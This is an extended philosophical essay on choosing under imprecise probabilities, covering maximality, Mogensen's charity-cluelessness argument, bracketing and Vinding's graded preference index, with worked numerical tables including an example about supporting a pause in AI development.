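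One decision-maker had a credal set in which each intervention's expected value initially ranged from −1.5 to 1.5. It chose the safe option unless an intervention was better under every probability function in the set. It did not intervene in any run, because its bounds included 0 at the start and only intervening could have narrowed them. A second decision-maker with the same credal set picked at random among the options it considered permissible. It earned an average total of about 670, against 661 for a precise Bayesian, a difference too small to be meaningful. It had eleven permissible options at first, fewer than two on average by step 100, and one by the end.

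This is not a case of belief inertia, because the bounds would have narrowed quickly if the cautious decision-maker had acted. The prior counted for as much as four observations, so an intervention with an average reading of 1 would have been preferred to the safe option after seven trials. Bewley's inertia assumption caused the failure. Maximality by itself permits both ways of choosing, so the simulation counts against adding that assumption when action is the only source of evidence. (The program actually tested for interval dominance, which agrees with maximality here only if the prior means of different interventions can vary independently.)

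The result also depends on feedback. In a second simulation, with a single choice and no feedback, acting on an arbitrary best guess did no better than flipping a coin.

The essay then compared two policies by calculation. Staying in a familiar field earns 1 per period. An unfamiliar field is favourable with probability p, and exploring it reveals whether it is. If it is, the explorer earns 2 per period. If not, the explorer loses 50 once and returns to the familiar field. Over T periods, exploring is better when p is above 51/(T + 51). If p ranges from 0.15 to 0.9, exploring is unanimously preferred when T is 500, where the threshold is about 0.09, but not when T is 250, where it is about 0.17.

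The essay criticised DiGiovanni's view that people understand the long-run effects of their actions too poorly to compare them. DiGiovanni replied that this view had never recommended inaction as a default. It holds that impartial altruism gives no reason to favour any option over another, including doing nothing, and people may have other reasons for choosing. The critic accepted that the view doesn't strongly favour inaction, but thought the information gained by acting favours action.

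DiGiovanni also objected that exploring may reveal some new considerations but not all of those that determine whether an action does more good than harm. In the essay's calculation, a single visit reveals everything relevant about the unfamiliar field.

Finally, DiGiovanni pointed out that nobody knows T. With p at its lower bound of 0.15, exploring loses about 28 units in expectation if T is 100 and gains about 32 if T is 500. If T could be either, the two policies are incomparable. Exploring is preferred throughout the credal set only if the lower bound on T is above 289 periods.

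## Choosing between charities when long-run effects are unknown

The verdict on the unfamiliar field depended on the number of periods that followed, which nobody knew. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds a similar difficulty in the everyday decision of where to give money. His working paper *Maximal cluelessness* (2019; final version 2021) compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children.

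The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on an average wish. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, achieves something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. The price of one wish would therefore buy between two and ten such outcomes. Peter Singer and other effective altruists, who try to give where their money does the most good, conclude that donors should fund the nets instead.

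### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen's argument starts from the indirect effects of saving lives, which continue for centuries. Someone who wants to do the most good has to count them all. Mogensen claims that, under any reasonable probability function, these effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between two acts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, estimates that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a donation that saves one child does more harm than good if it raises the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 10,000 trillion.

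The evidence about these effects is thin and conflicting. When fewer children die, more people survive to adulthood, but parents also choose to have fewer children, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since it would strain the environment more but also contain more inventors. Mogensen thinks a person should respond to such evidence with a credal set rather than a single probability function.

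The argument also depends on this set being wide enough to include at least one probability function that favours Make-A-Wish. If it does, maximality does not rank the Against Malaria Foundation above Make-A-Wish. Mogensen does not recommend Make-A-Wish, because other functions in the set favour the Against Malaria Foundation.

Mogensen admits that nobody can prove the set must be this wide. Roger White suggested that a credal set should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, but James Joyce found a counterexample. Suppose someone draws a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a counterpart equally biased towards the other. The coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, yet we should assign heads a probability of exactly 1/2. Without a general rule for how wide the set should be, Mogensen relies on the intuition that the evidence about charities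 is ambiguous enough, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies it.

Mogensen is just as cautious in endorsing maximality, claiming only that the rule is too plausible to rule out. Mogensen is also "inclined to believe" that the usual effective altruist rankings are true, but we lack a decision theory that supports those rankings, gives the long run its full weight and does not understate the uncertainty. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that Mogensen never justifies this trust in the usual rankings. It also argues that *Maximal Cluelessness* itself understates the uncertainty by leaving out considerations that nobody has thought of yet.

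With only two charities, E-admissibility and maximality give the same answer, but they could disagree if there were a third. Suppose Make-A-Wish is better than the nets under some probability function because, under that function, nets are expected to lead to harmful population growth. A family planning charity would then presumably be better still. If some such alternative beats Make-A-Wish under every function on which Make-A-Wish beats the nets, E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish. Maximality still permits it unless a single alternative is better under every function. Mogensen doubts that there are reliable alternatives of this kind, since many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or made things worse.

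### A toy calculation

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Giving to charity A does 1 unit more direct good than giving to charity B. It also changes the long run by +1,000 with probability p and by −1,000 otherwise. A's expected advantage is

1 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 999,

which is zero at p = 0.4995. If A's direct advantage doubles to 2, the break-even probability falls only to 0.499. For a direct advantage d and a long-run effect of plus or minus L, it is 1/2 − d/(2L), so it approaches one half as L grows.

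| Direct advantage | Bounds on p | A's expected advantage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4990 to 0.55 | −1 to 101 | Incomparable |
| 1 | 0.4996 to 0.55 | 0.2 to 101 | A preferred |
| 2 | 0.4990 to 0.55 | 0 to 102 | Tie at the lower bound |
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | −99 to 101 | Incomparable |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | −98 to 102 | Incomparable |
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.4990 | −99 to −1 | B preferred |

The lower bounds in the first two rows differ by 0.0006, and that difference determines whether the donor may give to B. It is hard to imagine evidence about the next thousand years that would support one bound over the other.

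If A had no direct advantage, the break-even probability would be 0.5. A's direct advantage of 1 therefore affects the verdict only if one of the bounds lies between 0.4995 and 0.5. In the earlier bet on E, which gained 60 or lost 40, an extra unit in both states would have lowered the break-even probability from 0.40 to 0.39, twenty times the shift here.

The threshold is close to one half because the possible gain and loss are equal. With a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 500, it would be close to one third, and the direct advantage would still barely change it. The direct advantage matters more when the long-run effects are smaller. If L is 10, the threshold is 0.45, and if L is less than 1, A is better whatever happens. Someone who discounts later benefits steeply enough can therefore avoid Mogensen's conclusion, but Mogensen assumes that a benefit does not count for less just because it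 comes later.

### Why the charities are not equally good

A donor who is certain that p is 0.4995 is indifferent between A and B, and would prefer A if it did even 0.01 units more direct good. By the sweetening formula, a donor with bounds of 0.45 and 0.55 would prefer A only if it did more than 99 extra units of direct good, and would prefer B only if it did more than 101 extra units. Even doubling or tripling the number of children saved would leave the charities incomparable.

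Small pieces of evidence can also fail to settle the choice. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* describes a person who cannot tell whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. The person gives some weight to an open letter supporting a pause, which has nearly 34,000 signatures. If the number rises to 40,000, every function in the credal set may shift slightly towards the pause without all of them favouring it. Similarly, evidence that moved the bounds in the toy calculation from 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.46 and 0.56 would not change the verdict.

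### DiGiovanni's case for maximality

DiGiovanni argues that maximality is the natural extension of expected utility to such cases. Each function in the credal set is one way of weighing the conflicting considerations, and the evidence gives no reason to choose one function over the rest. A preference therefore depends on an arbitrary choice unless it holds under all of them. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, compare this to a common treatment of vague words, on which a statement is definitely true only if it is true however one makes the words precise. They add that a stricter rule would forbid some acts even though no available act is better, which seems out of place if only consequences matter.

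Critics often complain that maximality permits too much. DiGiovanni replies that it gives sensible answers about ordinary goals. No plausible probability function makes wandering blindly into the road safer than using the pavement, so a person who wants to avoid injury has a definite preference for the pavement. On this view, the charities are incomparable because improving the whole future is such an ambitious goal, not because the decision rule is flawed.

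This reply works only for people with the ordinary goal. Walking into the road also has unknown long-run effects, so someone who cared only about the total good might find it incomparable with staying on the pavement. DiGiovanni accepts such results and leaves these choices to other moral reasons, such as a duty to address ongoing atrocities or a rule against dishonesty. A donor could choose the nets for a reason like these, but could not claim to expect them to do more good overall.

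DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, divides a broader version of the argument into three premises. The normative premise is that, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs some argument that an idealized version of themselves, able to weigh every consequence, would give that act a higher expected value. The conceptual premise is that if people's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no such argument and need not force themselves to make a best guess. The empirical premise is that people's understanding is that coarse. The conclusion is that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other.

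| Reply | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|
| The nets are obviously better, so the argument must contain a mistake | Normative |
| Donors should set aside the effects they cannot assess | Normative |
| Donors should act on their best guess | Conceptual |
| The unknown effects cancel out | Empirical |
| The credal set is not so wide | Empirical |

DiGiovanni attributes the first reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell and to Mogensen, and answers that nobody can tell by intuition alone which act has the better total consequences. A judgement about the total has to rest on judgements about the individual consequences, and there are too many consequences to trust an intuition about their sum.

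### Narrower bounds and best guesses

Arguing for a narrower credal set may not make the charities comparable. In the toy calculation, even bounds of 0.499 and 0.501 are wide enough to make them incomparable. To prefer A, the donor needs a lower bound above 0.4995, which requires evidence that makes A's long-run effects at least about as likely to be good as bad under every function in the set.

If the unknown effects cancelled out, so that p was exactly 0.5, the long-run terms would add up to zero and A would be ahead by its direct advantage of 1. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that effects do cancel out when they come from the unpredictable ways any act changes who is born. Such symmetry is well justified in Joyce's urn, because the coins come in matching pairs. With the charities, the donor has particular reasons to expect good effects and different reasons to expect bad ones,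 and nothing suggests that they balance to within 0.0005. DiGiovanni adds that even if they seemed to balance, discovering one new consideration would upset the balance.

Michael Dickens rejects the conceptual premise in *Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess*, an entry in the August 2026 EA Forum event. He argues that people should act as if they had precise probabilities, even when they cannot state them or explain where they come from. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, and forecasters predict political events better than chance without being able to list everything that might happen. Dickens regards the far future as a harder case of the same problem and sees no principled point at which forecasting becomes impossible.

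In an essay on best guesses, DiGiovanni grants that forecasters have a good record but notes that nobody has tested them on the far future. Even if their record showed that the second decimal place of a probability is informative, a decision about rare events in the far future could depend on the third or a later one. The toy calculation is similarly sensitive, since a best guess of 0.50 favours A by 1 and a best guess of 0.49 favours B by 19. Using a best guess does produce a ranking, but it gives the direct benefit no more influence than before. DiGiovanni therefore advises people who rely on best guesses to look for the acts that come out best after weighing even far-fetched considerations, and buying nets may not be among those acts.

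Some people would reach a best guess by taking a weighted average of the functions in the credal set. Equal weights on all values of p from 0.45 to 0.55 give an average of 0.5, which favours A by 1. If the lower bound is 0.448 instead, the average is 0.499, which favours B by 1. Maximality treats the charities as incomparable in both cases, so here the average is more sensitive to the bounds than maximality.

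Equal weights also depend on how one describes the possibilities. DiGiovanni's essay uses Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with side lengths between 0 and 1. Equal weights on every length give a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is at most 1/2, but equal weights on every face area give 1/4. Weights based on intuition avoid this problem, but people's intuitions may conflict just as much as the original considerations.

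### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Many people would say that a donor should ignore the effects nobody can assess and decide on the rest. Kollin and colleagues call this *bracketing* and develop two versions of it. In their model of Mogensen's case, a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation provides nets that give one child a benefit of 10, and a gift to Make-A-Wish grants a wish that gives another child a benefit of 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 otherwise. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after the Make-A-Wish gift and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after the Against Malaria Foundation gift. The Make-A-Wish gift therefore has an expected value of 6, and the Against Malaria Foundation gift has one between −60 and 15, so the two are incomparable. The Against Malaria Foundation gift would be preferred if the upper bound fell from 0.8 to below 0.36.

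*Bottom-up bracketing* considers each beneficiary separately, drops those for whom the two acts are incomparable, and adds up the expected benefits for the rest. If future generations drop out, the nets are better by 10 to 1. *Top-down bracketing* uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the total is comparable, and ranks one act higher if it is better for at least one of these groups and worse for none. Kollin and colleagues report that this method also selects the nets.

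With the bounds they give, however, neither version does. A gift to the Against Malaria Foundation is never better for future generations than a gift to Make-A-Wish, and the two tie at the bound of 0.30. Kollin and colleagues use the weak test, which counts this as a preference for Make-A-Wish, so future generations stay in the comparison and the charities remain unranked. Lowering the bound to 0.29 would produce the result they intended. A method for setting aside uncertain effects can therefore be as sensitive to the bounds as maximality is.

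Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because of a case with three people, here called Ann, Bob and Cal.

| Option | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| f | Ann 1, Bob 10, Cal 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0, Cal 10 |
| g | Ann 0, Bob 0, Cal 20 | Ann 0, Bob 20, Cal 0 |

Option g produces a total of 20 and f a total of 11, whether or not the event happens. But f is better for Bob if the event's probability is above 2/3, and better for Cal if it is below 1/3. If the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, neither option is better for Bob or Cal across the whole range, so bottom-up bracketing drops them both and selects f because it is better for Ann. Top-down bracketing selects g because the options are comparable by their totals for all three people, and g's total is higher. With bounds of 0.4 and 0.6, g is better for both Bob and Cal, so nobody drops out and both versions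 select g.

An essay that shared second place in the August 2026 competition defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that reasons to help come from individual people. On this view, the donor should choose f, because Ann has a complaint if the donor chooses g, while neither Bob nor Cal has a definite complaint about either option. In comments published by Aldred and Tremlett, Mogensen doubts that nobody is worse off under f. If "Twiggy" names whoever would receive 20 under g, f is certain to be worse for Twiggy. Whether f harms anyone therefore depends on how one identifies people across the possible outcomes.

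DiGiovanni, who was also a judge, found the essay's method convincing and moved somewhat towards the bottom-up version, but thought that moments in people's lives might be better units than whole lives. He also doubted that any well-motivated version of bracketing would help donors in practice. A gift to the Against Malaria Foundation seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Bracketing does not set these people aside, because one of the two gifts is definitely better for each of them.

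A simple case from Kollin and colleagues has the same structure. One act gives a benefit of 1 to one person with probability p, and the other gives a benefit of 1 to someone else with probability 1 − p. If p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, each person clearly does better under one of the acts, so bottom-up bracketing keeps both people. The total expected benefits of the two acts are incomparable because p could be above or below 0.5.

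## One dissenting probability function and bounds that are vague

The bounds in the charity calculation were invented, so nobody had to defend a lower bound of 0.4996 over one of 0.4990. People who state their own credal sets have to choose the bounds, and they may admit that other numbers would have served as well. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni gives the example of a person who assigns a probability from 0.45 to 0.65 that a pause in AI development would lower the risk of human extinction. A pause might give safety research and political institutions time to catch up, but the less careful developers might ignore it and pull ahead. DiGiovanni regards the endpoints as vague, and would not firmly classify 0.42, 0.45 or 0.5 as inside or outside the interval. Bounds of 0.42 and 0.66 would describe the person equally well.

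An entry in the August 2026 essay competition applies maximality to this example with three options: supporting a pause, opposing one, and doing neither. Suppose supporting a pause gains 50 if a pause lowers the risk and loses 50 if it does not, while opposing it reverses those payoffs. Supporting then breaks even when the probability that a pause lowers the risk is 0.5, and all three options are maximal whether the bounds are 0.45 and 0.65 or 0.42 and 0.66. If supporting instead gains 56 or loses 44, the break-even probability falls to 0.44. These stakes are invented. The table compares supporting a pause with doing neither.

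| Bounds on p | Gain 50, loss 50 | Gain 56, loss 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.65 | −5 to 15, incomparable | 1 to 21, support preferred |
| 0.42 to 0.66 | −8 to 16, incomparable | −2 to 22, incomparable |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0 to 20, tie at the lower bound | 6 to 26, support preferred |

With the unequal stakes, supporting a pause is the only maximal act if the bounds are 0.45 and 0.65. All three acts are maximal if the bounds are 0.42 and 0.66, although the person sees no reason to prefer either pair of bounds as a description of their beliefs.

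### Do only the endpoints count?

According to the same entry, maximality replaces the interval from 0.45 to 0.65 with its two endpoints, and so loses what the interval was supposed to express: that it would take stronger evidence to make a pause look harmful than to make it look helpful. In interesting cases, according to the entry, the person ends up in the same position as someone with exactly even odds.

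The first part is right for any comparison between two acts, since a preference that holds at both endpoints holds everywhere between them. But the asymmetry remains even if we consider only the endpoints. With equal stakes, supporting a pause must be sweetened by more than 5 to be preferred to doing nothing, while doing nothing must be sweetened by more than 15 to be preferred to supporting a pause. Someone with a single probability of 0.5 would be indifferent between the two acts, and sweetening either by half a unit would make them prefer it.

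The charge also doesn't carry over to E-admissibility, which can permit an act that is best only in the middle of the interval.

The entry suggests that a defender could recast maximality as a principle of caution, under which a person chooses an act only if its most pessimistic case beats the most optimistic case for every alternative. Interval dominance uses this test, which is much harder to pass than maximality's.

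The entry also compares the search for a dissenting function to motivated reasoning, because the person looks for a scenario in which each option fails and ignores how likely the scenario is. But looking for a counterexample is the normal way to test a claim about every member of a set. It would be better to ask whether a preference should require every function in the set to agree.

### Why the edge is vague

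Rinard (2013) argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that no interval has the right endpoints. In her example, Candace knows that one urn contains only green marbles and knows nothing about the colours in a second. She should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the second, so no function in her credal set can give green from the second a probability of 1. A third urn holds a million marbles, all but one of them green. She should also be more confident of drawing green from that urn than from the second, which rules out every probability of 0.999999 or more. Complete ignorance about the second urn therefore doesn't justify bounds of 0 and 1.

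Rinard does not replace the bounds with another exact pair. A probability of 0.00000001 is clearly too low to describe Candace's opinion, but there is no lowest number that fits it, just as there is no first shade between orange and red that counts as borderline red. Some theorists would use a fuzzy set, to which functions can belong to different degrees. Rinard replies that they would still have to say which is the lowest probability that belongs to a degree above zero.

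Rinard's own proposal is to interpret intervals more weakly. Bounds of 0.00001 and 0.99999 would then mean only that numbers outside them definitely do not describe Candace's opinion, and would imply nothing about the numbers inside. On this interpretation, many intervals can be accurate at once, and narrower ones are more specific. Rinard conjectures that no formal description of belief can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible.

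Under maximality, narrowing an accurate interval can turn incomparability into a preference, but it can't remove a preference. A person who is sure that nothing below 0.45 belongs in the interval can therefore ignore the wider bounds and support the pause at a break-even of 0.44, but DiGiovanni's person isn't sure of that.

One might instead call a preference definite only if it holds on every acceptable choice of bounds. Across the three intervals in the table, supporting a pause would be definitely preferred to doing nothing when break-even is below 0.42, and definitely incomparable with it when break-even is between 0.50 and 0.65. From 0.42 to 0.50, whether it is preferred would depend on the bounds. But requiring a preference to hold on all three intervals is the same as applying maximality to a single wider one, from 0.42 to 0.70, and the person has no better reason to stop at 0.42 than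 they had to stop at 0.45. In the forum discussion, Clifton was willing to say that it can be vague whether one act is better than another, which would remove the sudden change. He conceded, however, that anyone who has to decide must still draw an arbitrary line.

### One function against all the others

Magnus Vinding uses this sensitivity to argue against maximality in general in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place in the competition. According to Aldred and Tremlett, he entered it as "unsharp" because he had dealt with all three judges before and thought blind review would be fairer.

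In his starkest case, a group of sentient beings will be tortured for life. The agent can do nothing, which prevents none of the torture, or choose an act whose expected effect ranges, across the credal set, from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing. An act may have enormously higher expected value than the alternative under nearly every function in the set, but if its expected value is even slightly lower under a single outlier, maximality does not prefer it. Vinding notes that Mogensen and David Thorstad raised the same worry in 2022, comparing the credal set to a committee on which any member has a veto.

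A convex set can't contain exactly one dissenter, because mixtures close enough to the dissenter will also dissent. But this hardly helps the rule. If the act's expected value runs from −1 to 1,000,000, the dissenting functions cover about a millionth of that range, and the expected loss is at most 1 under any of them.

Vinding's second objection is that under maximality most changes in the evidence make no difference, but a trivial one can matter enormously. Raising the lower expectation from −500,000 to −1 leaves the two acts incomparable, while raising it from −1 to 1 makes the act preferred. When a commenter summarized this as too much sensitivity to small changes, Vinding replied that the rule is generally too *insensitive*, and that this is why its few thresholds matter so much.

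He then poses a dilemma for defenders about ordinary choices. Suppose they let far-fetched possibilities into the credal set, such as that we live in a simulation, along with possibilities nobody has thought of. Unanimity might then fail even for ordinary safety precautions, which Vinding regards as close to a refutation of the rule. If they keep such possibilities out, precautions are preferred over short periods, but the preference must vanish at some point as the period grows. For example, suppose an act has a direct benefit of 1, and each year considered adds 0.01 of uncertainty in either direction to the expected value of its side effects. Over 99 years, the act's expected value ranges from 0.01 to 1.99, so it is preferred to doing nothing. Over 101 years, the range is −0.01 to 2.01, so the act and doing nothing are incomparable.

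Someone who always acts to prevent the torture complies with maximality at every step, and crossing the threshold changes only whether doing nothing is also allowed. Vinding accepts that unanimity may be enough for a full preference. DiGiovanni's argument about cluelessness also needs the claim that, without unanimity, a person has no impartial reason at all to favour either act. Vinding rejects that claim, and the formal rule doesn't imply it, because the rule covers only preference and permission.

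### A graded index

Vinding proposes that one act can be better than another to a degree. For an act compared with doing nothing, he takes the range of its expected value and subtracts the share of the range below zero from the share above it. If the lower expectation is a and the upper is b, with zero between them, the degree is

(a + b)/(b − a).

The degree is the midpoint of the range divided by half its width, except that it is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if the whole range is below. The act that might add a nanosecond of torture scores almost 1. In the example with side effects, the degree is 1 up to 100 years, 0.99 at 101 years and 0.1 at 1,000 years, so the case for acting weakens gradually.

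Here are the degrees to which supporting a pause is better than doing nothing.

| Bounds on p | Gain 50, loss 50 | Gain 56, loss 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.42 to 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

With unequal stakes, the choice of bounds decided the verdict under maximality, but it makes a modest difference under the index. With equal stakes, it makes a larger difference under the index. The first two intervals both gave plain incomparability under maximality but give different degrees under the index, and the degree ranges from a third to 1 across all three intervals. Under the index, the vague bounds have some influence on every comparison.

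This version can't rank several acts against each other, since an act worth between 0.01 and 0.02 would score higher than one worth between −0.01 and a billion. To compare any two acts, Vinding therefore divides the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of their half-widths. An act that is better under every probability function is fully favoured regardless of the formula. The formula matters if, for example, A ranges from −1 to 100, B ranges from −100 to 1, and neither is better under every function. The midpoints are then 49.5 and −49.5 and both half-widths are 50.5, so A is favoured to a degree of 99/101, or about 0.98. The formula matches an index that Sengupta and Pal published in 2000 for ranking intervals.

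The exception for unanimity brings back a version of the problem that the index was meant to solve. Suppose B is worth 0, 50 and 100 under three probability functions, and A is worth 0.01 more under each. A is then favoured to degree 1. If A's value under the second function drops by 0.02, to 49.99, A is worse than B by 0.01 under that function. The exception no longer applies, and the formula gives a degree of 0.0001. Vinding mentions the option of using the formula alone. That removes the jump, but A is then favoured to a degree of only 0.0001 even when it is better under every function.

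When everything depends on one event, someone who follows the index will always choose the same act as a person whose single probability is the midpoint of the interval. This is because an act's expected utility changes at a constant rate with p, so the midpoint of its range is its expected utility at the midpoint of the interval. Bounds of 0.45 and 0.65 have a midpoint of 0.55, while bounds of 0.42 and 0.66 have a midpoint of 0.54, so the two descriptions lead to different choices if break-even is 0.545. The degrees are small, at 0.05 and −0.04, but anyone who must choose needs to know the direction.

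Elga objected that someone who bets at the midpoint treats sparse evidence as if it fixed an exact price. Vinding can answer that the index also shows how weak the case is. He defends the midpoint as the value least biased towards either end and the one that minimizes the largest possible error. He also says that the case for grading does not depend on this formula.

### Adding the same thing to both acts

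With more than two extreme points, the midpoints may not match any single probability function, and the index can reverse its ranking of two acts when both change in the same way. Clifton raised this objection in the discussion under the essay, and Vinding replied with an example. In it, four states have entirely unknown probabilities, so each extreme point makes one state certain. Z is a background prospect that the person will face whichever act they choose.

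| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A + Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B + Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

All the half-widths are 1. Without Z, A is favoured to a degree of (0 − (−1))/2 = 0.5. With Z, the degree is (−1 − 0)/2 = −0.5, so B is favoured just as strongly. Adding Z doesn't change the differences between A and B in the four states, which are still 1, −1, −1 and 1. Under maximality, A and B are incomparable with or without Z.

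This violates the independence axiom, which Bewley kept when he dropped completeness. In comments published by Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton calls the failure "pretty bad" for something meant to track which act has better consequences. Vinding defends the reversal, saying it may reflect a real disagreement about what the comparison should depend on. If it should depend on the range of plausible totals, then Z is relevant because it changes which functions produce the best and worst totals. He agrees that it would be highly implausible for adding Z to change which outcome is better once the uncertainty is resolved.

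The defence is hardest to accept for the people the essay addresses, who want to count every consequence in the universe. Any one person's choice leaves nearly all of the total value unaffected. If Z is a thousand times larger, A + Z runs from −1,001 to 999 and B + Z from −1,000 to 1,000. B is still favoured, but only to a degree of 0.0005, and which act is favoured depends on which probability functions happen to be most optimistic and most pessimistic about things the person can't affect.

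Clifton would rather take the midpoint of the differences, favouring A if the midpoint of A − B over the credal set is above zero. Any shared background cancels out. In Vinding's example the difference runs from −1 to 1 with or without Z, so the rule favours neither act. The rule also has a natural interpretation in terms of regret, since it favours A when the most the person could lose in expectation by taking A instead of B is less than the most they could lose by taking B instead of A.

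The cost, as Clifton acknowledges, is that the rule can go round in a circle. The following example uses three states with unknown probabilities.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A − B is 2, −1 and −1, so its range is −1 to 2 and its midpoint is 0.5. B − C and C − A take the same values in a different order, so they have the same midpoint, and the person favours A over B, B over C and C over A. Vinding's index avoids this cycle because all three acts have the same range, from 0 to 2, and so tie. Clifton is not sure that a graded preference has to be free of cycles. But the midpoint rule would not help someone who must pick one of the three, whereas maximality always permits at least one of them.

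### Does a credal set contain anything to grade?

Mogensen, whose argument about charities relies on maximality, found the idea of grading hard to interpret. In his comments on the essay, he says that whether A should be weakly preferred to B seems to be a yes-or-no question, unless statements can be true to intermediate degrees.

A commenter under the essay went further and argued that a credal set has no structure for a graded rule to use. On this view, the set comes from an incomplete ranking of probability functions by plausibility. A person discards any function that is less plausible than another available one. The remaining functions are not ranked against each other, so none is an outlier in any sense that matters, and an extreme point is extreme only geometrically. It makes no sense to say that most of the set favours A, because there is no measure of how much authority each part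 of the set has. The bounds may still be vague, but only because it can be unsettled whether one function is more plausible than another.

Vinding replies that if people can tell plausible functions from implausible ones, it would be surprising if they couldn't make finer distinctions too. DiGiovanni considers such distinctions in *Should you go with your best guess?*. For example, the person might expect further thought to lead them closer to 0.45 than to 0.65. He answers that such intuitions often conflict, and that a person can treat their leaning towards 0.45 as one more piece of evidence without adopting an exact set of weights.

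The commenter's argument works against counting functions, but Vinding's torture case can be settled without counting them. Under the dissenting function, acting adds a nanosecond of torture, while under others doing nothing adds many lifetimes of it. Those magnitudes are already in the credal set, so a person who compares the largest possible regrets will act without giving any function more weight than another. Weights become necessary when acting does much more harm under the dissenting function. If the act would double the torture under a single function, comparing regrets no longer gives a clear answer, and someone who still wants to act has to explain why that function should count for less.

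DiGiovanni objects that equal weights depend on how one describes the possibilities, and the same objection applies to midpoints of probabilities. The midpoint of 0.45 and 0.65 is 0.55, but if the bounds are expressed as odds, their midpoint corresponds to a probability of about 0.57. The objection is weaker against Vinding's index, which takes midpoints of expected utilities, because the utility scale can't be redescribed in that way.

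In the discussion, he also objects to the index on the grounds that vagueness returns at the level of degrees. For the long-run effects of most acts, he sees no reason to think that the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end, or nearer to it. Clifton agrees, and expects the bounds to be so vague that nobody could say whether one act is definitely better than another to any degree. The invented charity figures support this objection. Lowering the lower bound from 0.45 to 0.448 reverses the index, as it reversed the equally weighted average, and the degree is only about 0.01 either way.

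Vinding accepts that some comparisons will remain unsettled, but expects far fewer of them than under maximality. He suggests comparing the strategy that seems best with the one that seems worst, since the gap between them may be large enough to settle the comparison despite the vagueness. As good strategies, he proposes research that improves our estimates, and building up funds and a pool of skilled people to act on the findings. DiGiovanni replies that building such capacity would have large unintended effects, which could easily outweigh the intended ones. Grading therefore helps most in cases like the torture example, where the range is very lopsided, and least in the long-run cases that prompted the essay.

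### Trimming the set

*Trimmed maximality*, the rule in another August 2026 entry, still requires unanimity, but only over part of the set. A is preferred to B if A has higher expected utility under every function except those in a small, symmetric margin at the boundary. The argument is that if nobody can say whether a boundary function belongs in the set, including it shouldn't by itself decide the verdict.

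For the pause, trimming 0.03 from each end changes the two intervals to 0.48–0.62 and 0.45–0.63. At a break-even of 0.44, supporting a pause now beats doing nothing under both intervals. But if the gain is 54 and the loss 46, break-even is 0.46, and the trimmed intervals give different results, as the original ones did at 0.44. For a single event, trimmed maximality is ordinary maximality with tighter bounds, so trimming moves the sensitive region without shrinking it.

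The entry concedes that the size of the margin is arbitrary but argues that trimming nothing is an equally substantive choice. That seems fair when the original bounds were drawn generously. But if the person tried to include only the functions that the evidence leaves open, trimming removes some they had a reason to keep. According to the entry, the rule probably won't settle judgements about the far future, where even functions near the middle of the set disagree. A reader asked for an example of an act that the rule would recommend and got no answer.

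### Nested sets matched to the stakes

An older approach doesn't require a single correct boundary. In 1982 Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin described Miss Julie, who is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in the first match and expects it to be even. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is far better but not which one. She might give every player a probability of one half of winning, yet be more willing to bet on the first match than on the second. Gärdenfors and Sahlin therefore added a measure of how reliable each probability function is, given what the person knows. The person sets a minimum level of reliability, discards the functions below it, and applies Gamma-maximin to the rest.

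Brian Hill's 2013 theory links the cut-off to the importance of the decision. A person has a series of nested sets of probability functions. Larger sets represent only the opinions the person holds with more confidence, and the person uses a larger set when the stakes are higher. Hill also combined the sets with Gamma-maximin, but they work with unanimous preference too. The table applies this approach to supporting a pause, with an inner interval and stakes chosen for illustration.

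| Gain and loss | Bounds used | Expected gain | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 and 44 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 6 to 16 | Support preferred |
| 5,600 and 4,400 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 100 to 2,100 | Support preferred |
| 560,000 and 440,000 | 0.42 to 0.66 | −20,000 to 220,000 | Incomparable |

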